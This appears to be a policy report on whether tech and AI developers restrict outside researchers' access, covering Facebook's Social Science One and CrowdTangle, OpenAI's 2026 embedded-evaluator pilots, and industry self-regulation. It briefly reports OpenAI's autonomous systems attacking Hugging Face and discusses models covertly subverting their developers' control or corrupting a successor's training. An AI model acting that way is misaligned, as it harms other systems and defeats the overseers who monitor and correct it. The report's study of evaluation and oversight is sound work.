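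The timing of a closure is also weaker evidence of its cause than it seems. When thousands of people use a tool to study a large platform, some of them will have published something embarrassing to the company in almost any month, so nearly every closure will follow a bad story, whatever its cause. This is another reason to give the CrowdTangle emails more weight than the timing of Edelson's call with Facebook.

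But a focus on closures can also make voluntary access look better than it is, because it leaves out companies that never gave access. Silverman told senators in 2022 that YouTube, TikTok, Telegram and Snapchat offered almost no useful transparency and so avoided nearly all the criticism that transparency brings. Facebook employees frequently discussed whether it would be better for their company to do nothing too.

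The partnerships that survive may also be the ones that never threatened anyone. Levi and Rajala note that companies in the simpler arrangements provide only data that fit their business interests, and that some partnerships work by avoiding sensitive topics. A ride-hailing company's years of sharing trip data with economists don't show how it would treat researchers looking for something dangerous.

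### Social Science One

Facebook's most ambitious research programme had an access intermediary from the beginning. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford designed it days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) describes the problem they wanted to solve. To see a company's data, academics have to work inside the company and give up the freedom to publish without its permission.

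The plan for Social Science One, a new organisation, divided academics into two groups. Its senior scholars would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever they needed at Facebook and give up the right to publish research based on it. They would decide which data could answer useful questions and choose outside researchers, who would publish without Facebook's approval. Eight foundations, with politics ranging from the Charles Koch Foundation to the Omidyar Network, would pay for the research instead of Facebook. If Facebook broke the agreement, Social Science One had to announce it without asking the company's permission.

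The founders expected to deliver the first large dataset in about two months, but it took twenty. By August 2019, 83 scholars had won approval but could use only part of the promised data. Nelson (2019), president of the council that administered the grants, wrote in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* that the foundations had given Facebook until September 30 to supply the rest and had recommended winding down the project if it failed to do so. Facebook missed the deadline. The foundations declined to extend their support, and the original grant programme wound down at the end of the year, according to the Hewlett Foundation, one of the eight foundations.

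Facebook finally released the data in February 2020, to 60 researchers at 30 universities, according to *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research* (Nayak, 2020). The dataset covered 38 million links shared on Facebook, with figures on who had viewed, clicked and shared them. Facebook had added random noise to the figures and censored some of them, a method called differential privacy, so that nobody could work out what any one person had done. The noise made most conclusions less certain and some legitimate questions impossible to answer.

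In BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Said It Would Give Detailed Data To Academics. They're Still Waiting*, one person familiar with the project said Facebook was holding back because it feared opening "a Pandora's box". That would fit the inconvenience explanation, but the source was anonymous. Joshua Tucker, a New York University professor who was waiting for the data, did not think Facebook was stalling, and the company had close to 20 employees on the project.

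King and Persily blamed the delay more on the law than on bad faith. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, they wrote that the greatest barrier was Facebook's reading of EU privacy law and of its settlement with the FTC. They thought Facebook's lawyers were too cautious, but conceded that they themselves would not face the penalties if the lawyers were right. Privacy law and poor preparation explain the delay better than fear of what researchers would find, since Facebook eventually released the data.

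### Whether the intermediary made withdrawal harder

In 2021 Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team and disabled the NYU researchers' accounts, but it kept supplying data through Social Science One. CrowdTangle's users had no common agreement with the company and nobody to negotiate for them, and their 50,000 signatures did not delay the closure. Twitter had an academic advisory board but did not consult it before changing its prices. For Social Science One, by contrast, Facebook had made specific promises to a named body and Zuckerberg had told Congress about the idea, so abandoning the project would have been conspicuous.

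Still, Social Science One's data access may have survived for reasons other than the intermediary. CrowdTangle gave reporters fresh rankings every day, while the Social Science One data stopped at July 2019 and reached the public mainly through academic papers, so Facebook had much less to fear from it. Facebook was also under heavy pressure from regulators, and King told BuzzFeed News that platforms knew they had to open up or risk more government oversight. An AI broker's access could likewise be secure because it covers only last year's models.

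The co-chairs could complain publicly, but they were slow to do so. In August 2019, with the project a year behind schedule, King still told reporters he was confident that Facebook would deliver. The co-chairs first joined a public protest on December 11, when they and their European advisers published a statement through Social Science One calling the situation "untenable". The data came two months later. King's patience may have been reasonable, but he also needed Facebook's cooperation to get the data.

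The intermediary protected the researchers' independence. King and Persily reported that Facebook had kept its promise to stay out of choosing researchers and approving papers, which is more than most AI developers offer their testers. The intermediary was less good at checking the data Facebook supplied, though vouching for it was part of its role. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the American figures left out about half of its US users, because it could not detect their political leanings. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes King as saying that dozens of papers had relied on the data by then.

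Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher who had signed the December 2019 protest, found the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published separately, as Smith (2021) reported in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*. Some researchers said they had lost months of work, and one reportedly suspected sabotage. Sabotage is unlikely, because the mistake made Facebook look worse. When Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis with the corrected data, the estimated share of clicks going to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. An error in Facebook's favour could have gone unnoticed for just as long. The December 2019 statement had asked for independent auditors to verify platforms' data, and nobody had appointed any.

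Social Science One also could not overrule Facebook's lawyers when they said that privacy law forbade something. It argued for more than a year, but Facebook bore the legal risk and so made the final decision. King and Persily, who had designed the leading voluntary model, eventually asked regulators to protect companies that shared data for research, and even to require them to share it.

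## What AI developers did when outside access became inconvenient

AI developers have a much shorter record than Facebook, and most of the relevant events happened between September and December 2026. As with Facebook, the test is what changed just before access shrank, and whether that change had to do with what outsiders had found or might find. The developers' motives are harder to judge because nothing as revealing as the CrowdTangle emails seems to have come out of an AI company.

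### AISI loses early access

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI normally tests such models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that the government had the same policy for every new frontier model. Neither company answered Kelly's questions before publication.

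The administration soon changed its mind. Developers could again show AISI their models before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carried a Reuters summary of a Telegraph story from October 11. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the gap between the Politico and Telegraph stories. That figure understates the loss, because all three models were already public when the first story ran, so lifting the request could not give AISI another chance to test them before release.

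The episode is weak evidence that developers themselves were reluctant. The White House wanted American testers to see the same models first, and none of these reports suggests that AISI had found something the companies wanted to hide. But the episode does show that voluntary access is easy to interrupt. The White House made a request, apparently without a legal order, and both companies seem to have complied. In the condition for taking part, the request raised *v*, the burden of cooperating with AISI, while Britain had no law that would have penalized the companies for refusing.

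Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released earlier that month without giving it to AISI first, is harder to classify. If the US official was right that the policy covered every new model, Anthropic may have been following the same request. But AISI had tested an OpenAI model only days before. Either US testers had already finished with that model, or the policy was less uniform than the official claimed and Anthropic chose not to wait for AISI. Mythos 5.1 may be a case of a developer skipping an inconvenient test, while the three later models are probably better evidence of US government policy than of developers' own choices.

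Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI's pre-release testing had identified dozens of vulnerabilities, but they think AISI can no longer count on early access. They want it to do more work that doesn't need a developer's consent, such as helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers. This is a sensible precaution, but it also means that a short interruption in access could lead a tester to put less effort into testing for years.

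### The September pledges

On September 12, ten days before those releases, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the promise followed revelations that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic had already said it would set up a similar programme. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding outside evaluators.

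Being inside the company matters partly because problems can arise before a model is finished. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. A misaligned model might also do damage inside the company, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Whether anyone notices depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model.

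On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum welcomed the leaders' calls in its open letter and set five minimum conditions for credible embedded evaluation.

1. Evaluators are independent. The developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them and never ties a reward to their findings. They keep full editorial control.
2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
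3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. The developer does not retaliate against reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on their funding afterwards.
5. Evaluators get the access of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including the same systems and candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

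Evaluators were pleased but wary. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for those two organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details from OpenAI and Apollo. The table compares these terms with Altman's pledge of ongoing access and with the Forum's conditions.

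| Term | Pledge or Forum condition | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access of a senior employee doing similar work | Whether models covertly subvert their developers' control; selected models, checkpoints and records | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December |
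| Staff interviews | Candid and one-to-one | Pre-approved employees; with others, only after informing OpenAI | None among the listed terms |
| Internal messages | Same systems as comparable employees | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
| Redaction | Time-limited, for critical interests only | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
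| Publication | Findings and evidence | Two reports, which can explain the effect of redactions | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

The row on messages relies on Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who told NPR that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages are useful to evaluators because they might include a complaint about a faulty monitor that nobody put in a formal report. OpenAI has reasons to hesitate, since company messages also contain customer data, legal advice and personal matters, but it could exclude the most sensitive channels and share the rest.

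OpenAI gave METR considerable freedom to investigate a narrow subject. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It can choose its own priorities, query versions of the model from different stages of the run, and read transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would examine the company's monitors.

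Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but outsiders learn little from an assessment done mainly for the developer.

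### From a conversation to a published finding

If an OpenAI engineer told an Apollo evaluator that a monitor had failed for a week during training, Apollo's rules would require the evaluator to involve OpenAI before the two discussed it in substance, unless OpenAI had pre-approved the engineer for such conversations. Even with pre-approval, Apollo could not publish what it heard unless it established the failure independently, perhaps from the monitoring records, or OpenAI formally attested to it. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it could not report the failure itself.

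The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee can be mistaken and a published rumour is hard to correct. Pre-approval is more damaging, because the engineers with the most worrying things to say may be people neither Apollo nor OpenAI's managers thought to list, and they are unlikely to speak up if the company has to be told first.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models could matter even more. If an unreleased model deceived its users in one test out of ten, and the released version in one out of a thousand, the public report could contain only the second figure. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see both, because it will receive the complete report. Seeing both is useful if the committee is willing to act, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

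### How the agreements compare with the Forum's conditions

OpenAI did best on variety, choosing four organisations that use different methods, and Mowshowitz considers the organisations credible. But all four are working on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so this phase does not cover, for example, the model's effects on teenagers.

The terms only partly protect Transluce's independence. Transluce is taking no payment apart from computing power, equipment and desks, and it keeps editorial control of its report. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. That screening is reasonable as long as OpenAI doesn't treat past criticism as a conflict.

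The agreements meet about half of the Forum's condition on transparency. Transluce can complain directly to the board committee if OpenAI's managers refuse access or demand unreasonable redactions, and can publicly report which requests they declined. But the Forum would have OpenAI redact only to protect critical interests, whereas Transluce's agreement allows redaction of any "non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. The terms Transluce lists include no protection against retaliation.

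The terms clearly fail the condition on access, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity eight weeks before Transluce announced the pilot. Apollo had also said that its terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Both groups went ahead anyway, probably because they judged that limited access was better than none, and OpenAI could be fairly sure that they would. An agreed minimum is therefore of limited use in securing access if the organisations that support it will accept less.

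OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list. The claim about standards is true in the sense that no regulator or industry body has imposed one. But the Forum had published AEF-1 in 2025 and its five conditions in September, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the pilot. Altman's promise also set a standard that OpenAI can check itself against, because it knows what access its employees have.

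The claim that access will deepen is more plausible. A company that has never had outsiders working among its researchers might well start with a small trial. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

### Apollo's complaint in December

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were quarrelling in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as if it covered only "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said the company was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

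By "initial", Chen may have meant that OpenAI would start with one part of one model and expand later, since the company had divided Apollo's assessment into two stages. But in November OpenAI had promised more than that even for the first stage, including several models and checkpoints, monitoring systems and a record of suspicious behaviour that the monitors had flagged. If Meinke described the offer accurately, OpenAI offered less access than it had announced, whatever Altman had meant in September.

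Access to only part of one training run would limit what Apollo could conclude. Apollo planned one report on whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, and another on safety tests, internal use and whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour. It might be able to say something useful on the first subject, though the incentive could have arisen in a part of the run it didn't see. It could say almost nothing about how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine.

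The talks were continuing when Faisal wrote on December 5, so it is too early to say that OpenAI has cut anything permanently. Nothing in the dispute suggests that Apollo had found anything unwelcome, since it had barely begun. OpenAI's position could reflect concern about secrets, the burden on staff, or what a wider search would find.

Apollo's willingness to complain is encouraging. It had negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and it considers that right essential. The co-chairs of Social Science One had a similar right but did not join a public protest until their project was more than a year late. Apollo took a risk by speaking sooner, because OpenAI still controls how much Apollo gets to see.

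### Anthropic and Google since their own pledges

Anthropic has given more access than OpenAI to one evaluator, the METR team that began receiving employee-like access in October. OpenAI has been stricter about what evaluators can see, while Anthropic's main restriction so far has been redacting METR's November assessment for publication. Wider access leads to more redaction, since the evaluator's report will contain more secrets for the company to remove.

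Google does not appear to have announced embedded evaluators of its own since Hassabis called for them in September, although it gave METR access to internal models early in the year. Two and a half months is a short time to negotiate such a contract, so Google's silence is only weak evidence that it has changed its mind.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked closely with outside organisations. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. Jasmine Wang, who had once led a team at AISI, helped run OpenAI's programme of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe).

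The following week, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they answered several allegations they said were circulating. One was that they had leaked information for a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They denied this and said the article had harmed their work. They had also heard claims about a shared board-level memo, and said these were a mistaken assumption that nobody had raised with them.

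Their accounts of outside contact are more specific. Korbak said the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along, and that he had followed the policies in place at the time. Balesni said board members and senior executives knew of his work, that he had checked with his managers, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case had little to do with outsiders. She had received access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She said she reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by accident.

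The letter presents OpenAI's side only as charges to rebut, and the people who wrote it were defending their reputations. They don't dispute that Korbak and Balesni had extensive outside contact or that Wang opened the email. The two sides disagree about whether the company had authorised the contact, whether the researchers shared anything they shouldn't have, and whether any of this justified dismissal. Both sides could be sincere. If the rules were changing during the investigation, the researchers may have followed the ones they knew while managers came to believe that confidential material was leaving too freely.

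If OpenAI fired Korbak as punishment for what METR learned about the Hugging Face attack, the dismissals would support the claim that developers retreat from bad findings. The timing is consistent with that motive, since the investigation had drawn public attention to the company's failures. But retaliation doesn't explain Wang's dismissal well, and concern about leaks could account for all three. Without the company's internal records, it would be a mistake to treat the firings as retaliation against METR.

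Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four organisations it chose in November. The fear of narrower access looks better founded, although OpenAI might have wanted lists of approved employees anyway. The researchers had also asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The November protocols on employee discussions partly meet this request, and clear rules at least protect employees who follow them.

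Employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs after working closely with evaluators will probably be more careful about what they volunteer, even in an approved interview. This caution may harm outside access more than formal restrictions do, and a conditional mandate that counted days of access or projects accepted would not measure it.

### What developers publish

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025.

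The editions are not strictly comparable, so those figures may overstate both the progress and the retreat. The 2025 edition changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so a harder test and a different group of developers probably account for some of the fall. Part of the earlier rise came from a change in method in 2024, when the Stanford team began asking developers to submit information about themselves and some disclosed things they had not published before.

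Stanford CRFM's 2025 *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI one point across the first 29 indicators, which mostly cover training data, computing power and environmental costs. The company earned it by naming its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and explaining how site owners can block it. It got no points for the size or sources of its training data, or for the computing power it used.

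One of those indicators is whether any financially independent outsider has direct access to the data used to build the model. OpenAI disclosed no such access and scored zero. Eleven months later it promised Apollo "relevant training data". That might be too small a part of the whole to earn a point, but it suggests that private access can grow while public disclosure stays poor. The index is therefore weak evidence of whether developers are withdrawing access from evaluators. But it shows why those evaluators matter, because readers who learn so little from the company have to rely on the few outsiders with access.

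### Less than promised, more than before

Whether outside access has eroded depends on the starting point. In 2025 Apollo had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the November agreement, Apollo was to have four months inside OpenAI, with access to earlier versions of models and some of the people who train them. OpenAI's older contracts required testers to get written approval before publishing anything, whereas Apollo and Transluce write their own reports and can tell readers when redactions weaken them. No outsider seems to have had employee-level access to OpenAI before September, so the company could not have taken it away in November.

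Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI admitted credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but he says the agreements don't keep Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning the September pledge, and he suspects the company is backing away from that pledge. He hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access instead.

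Low initial access explains most of the evidence on formal access better than erosion does. A broken promise still does harm, though. Apollo committed six people to the project, and the public heard about "employee-like access" in September but did not learn about pre-approved employees until November. If OpenAI does confine Apollo to part of one model's training, it will have narrowed an offer it had announced in writing. That would be closer to erosion than failing to deliver what a chief executive posted on social media.

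It would also be a bad sign for access through a broker. OpenAI picked these four organisations, approved at least some of their staff and agreed on their questions in advance. A university team sent by a broker, with a question OpenAI had not chosen, could expect less cooperation.

Transluce's pilot should provide better evidence soon. Staff can ask for more access as they work, and the report will list which requests OpenAI approved and which it declined.

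## Whether the threat of regulation keeps companies taking part

In November 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The library replaced CrowdTangle, which Meta closed in August 2024. Two Canadian researchers who tried an early version of the library found that it covered far more posts than CrowdTangle, according to Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta’s New Content Library and Content Library API* (2024). The library also shows how many views each post received, which CrowdTangle didn't do, to the annoyance of Facebook's executives in 2020.

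Clegg explains in *New Tools to Support Independent Research* that the researchers apply to the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), a data archive at the University of Michigan. Meta does not vet them itself. ICPSR also runs a secure online workspace where they can analyse the posts. It is therefore an access intermediary, but it works under contract to Meta, which decides what the Library contains.

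Applicants must belong to an academic or nonprofit institution and study a scientific or public interest question. Meta also admits its fact-checking partners. For-profit news organisations cannot apply, so a New York Times reporter could not use the Library to compile the lists that Kevin Roose made with CrowdTangle.

The Canadian testers found the Library harder to use than CrowdTangle. In late 2023 they could retrieve at most 500,000 posts a week and could take only summaries, such as charts, out of the workspace. The system deleted their files after 30 days, and journal reviewers could not check the underlying data. Meta has since relaxed some of these limits, and by August 2024 researchers could download posts by widely known people and organisations.

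Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024), the notice it left in the old tool's place, says one reason the company designed the Library was "to help us meet new regulatory requirements". The most important of these was the DSA, which since August 2023 had required the largest platforms to let eligible researchers study public data. So the Library is better evidence for the effect of a law than for that of a threat.

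Meta paused its 2022 plan to close CrowdTangle as the EU's Digital Services Act gained support. The threat of regulation apparently kept Meta from ending researchers' access then, but Meta barely maintained the tool before its replacement, the Meta Content Library, was ready.

Researchers outside the EU benefited too. The DSA's duty covers research into risks within the EU, but Meta's eligibility rules did not require any connection to Europe, and in September 2024 it was still adding features for everyone. Once Meta had built the Library, admitting a sociologist in Ohio took little extra effort, though Meta could probably stop admitting her without breaking EU law. AI developers would have less reason to admit researchers the law doesn't cover, because each extra project with deep access to a model takes up staff time and computing power.

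### The Network Advertising Initiative

In the late 1990s, advertising companies such as DoubleClick began tracking people across websites to decide which ads to show them. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, took an interest, and by November 1999 a group of these companies had formed the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) to regulate themselves. In July 2000 the FTC endorsed the group's rules but still asked Congress for a law, partly to deal with companies that never joined or that dropped out.

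Congress did not pass new privacy legislation. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon to recommend any, and the threat of regulation largely went away for several years. *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon 2007) traces what happened to the NAI's membership. It was written for the World Privacy Forum, a research group that campaigns for consumer privacy. The NAI kept no public list of past members, so the World Privacy Forum reconstructed one from archived copies of the NAI's website.

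| Date | Full members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | 10 | 0 |
| November 2000 | 12 | 0 |
| November 2001 | 5 | 0 |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| November 2005 | 7 | 17 |
| November 2006 | 8 | 17 |
| August 2007 | 10 | 0 |

The fall from 12 members to two in two years is weaker evidence than it looks that companies leave when regulators lose interest, because the dot-com bubble burst in the same years. Five of the 12 members in 2000 belonged to a single internet company, CMGI, which merged or closed most of them. NetGravity was a division of DoubleClick, and 24/7 Media merged with Real Media in 2001. Most of the first year's fall therefore came from companies disappearing rather than deciding that they no longer needed to regulate themselves.

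Stronger evidence comes from 2002, when the NAI created an associate membership that did not require companies to follow its rules, and two full members, L90 and 24/7, moved into it. Both were still in business and still wanted to be listed as members. This is roughly what one would expect when the threat of a law weakens, since a company that no longer fears one can ask for easier terms instead of leaving. But both companies were short of money, which could also explain the move, and 24/7 became a full member again by 2004, when the advertising market was recovering and the FTC had not yet proposed anything new.

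The threat of regulation affected the NAI's rules more clearly than its membership. The rules stayed the same for seven years. Then the FTC proposed new guidelines for the industry, and the NAI prepared to update its own, according to ClickZ's *Behavioral Targeting Firms to Reassess Self-Regulation Rules*. By then AOL and Yahoo were members and Google was about to join.

The NAI's associate members show that a list of participants can mean little. In November 2006 they included Zango, a maker of pop-up advertising software that agreed that month to pay $3 million to settle FTC charges. A year earlier they had included TRUSTe, which was responsible for enforcing the NAI's rules. The World Privacy Forum found that companies dropped out and rejoined "without any apparent consequence". Even in 2007, one advertising expert estimated that only about ten of at least 50 companies in the business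 were full members. An AI access agreement with a similar lower tier could gain signatories every year while researchers' access shrank.

### Twitter and the disinformation code

In May 2023 Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, announced that Twitter had left the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation. Its signatories promised, among other things, to give researchers better access to data. Twitter had signed the latest version of the code in June 2022, four months before Elon Musk bought the company.

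On a simple view of how threats work, this was an odd time to leave. The DSA was already law, and its main duties would apply to Twitter three months later. But the condition for taking part that was set out earlier assumes that a law comes only if the company refuses. If the law may come anyway, what matters is how much refusing adds to the chance of it:

*v* − *r* ≤ (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *m*

Here *p*₁ is the chance of a law if the company refuses and *p*₀ is the chance if it takes part. For Twitter in May 2023, both were 1, because staying in the code could not prevent the DSA. The right-hand side was therefore zero, and Twitter needed some other reason to stay. One possible reason was that the Commission intended to consider participation when judging whether platforms complied with the DSA. Meta and Google stayed, but Twitter left. Musk had already ended free data access for researchers and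 evidently did not think the code was worth the effort.

Twitter's exit therefore shows that even very strong legal pressure won't keep a company in a voluntary arrangement if the company would face the same pressure whether or not it stayed. Twitter did not leave because a threat had faded. The same reasoning may explain Meta's caution in 2022, when the DSA's text was not yet final and closing CrowdTangle might have encouraged lawmakers to make it stricter.

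### Whether members do what they promised

A company can stay in an arrangement and still do little, as Meta did with CrowdTangle. The best-known test of whether membership changes behaviour comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. Its main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any of them for failing to comply.

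King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the programme's members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires factories to file. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme grew from 130 member companies in 1990 to 160 by 1996, and its members owned about a third of the facilities.

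King and Lenox first weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size, making a given type of product, would normally emit each year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions. This let them compare a large pesticide factory with a small one after accounting for size.

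The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler analysis they improved more slowly, but this result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox gave each company its own baseline. That method can detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

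Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox could tell that Responsible Care did not deserve the credit for its members' large reductions because the law made every plant report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. No similar reporting requirement exists for research access to AI models. An access agreement should at least make the intermediary publish how many requests each developer received, how many it refused and how long researchers had to wait. The finding about who joined Responsible Care is also a reason not to read much into a developer's decision to sign an agreement, because a developer with a poor safety record may have the most to gain from signing.

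The nuclear industry did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Rees thought it helped that the industry was small and competed little, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its own assessment to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. There are also few frontier AI developers, but they compete fiercely. If one reported another to CAISI, CAISI would have no power to act.

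An industry representative told Duke University's student newspaper that Responsible Care had since replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

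### Watching and threatening

The other study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), complicates this view. It examined US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn which of those that promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance.

Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky summarizes the finding as showing that monitoring by regulators matters more than their threats.

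The result about threats counts against a conditional mandate, which is meant to make companies join by threatening them. Regulators tend to threaten facilities that are already in trouble, which may partly explain the result. But it is also plausible that companies that join under threat do only what the agreement lists.

The surveillance result is hard to apply directly to AI. Clean Air Act inspectors have a legal right to enter a factory, so a company cannot escape their attention by leaving a voluntary programme. The closest thing most AI developers have to inspectors is outside evaluators, who need the developer's permission, so a developer that stops cooperating also ends the surveillance that would have encouraged it to cooperate. Short and Toffel's findings are therefore a reason to give some public body a legal right to inspect developers, even if research access stays voluntary.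 They also suggest that a voluntary agreement will do least to improve the developers with the worst records.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the same day that opponents blocked an AI bill in the Senate, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

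1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and that stop them from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

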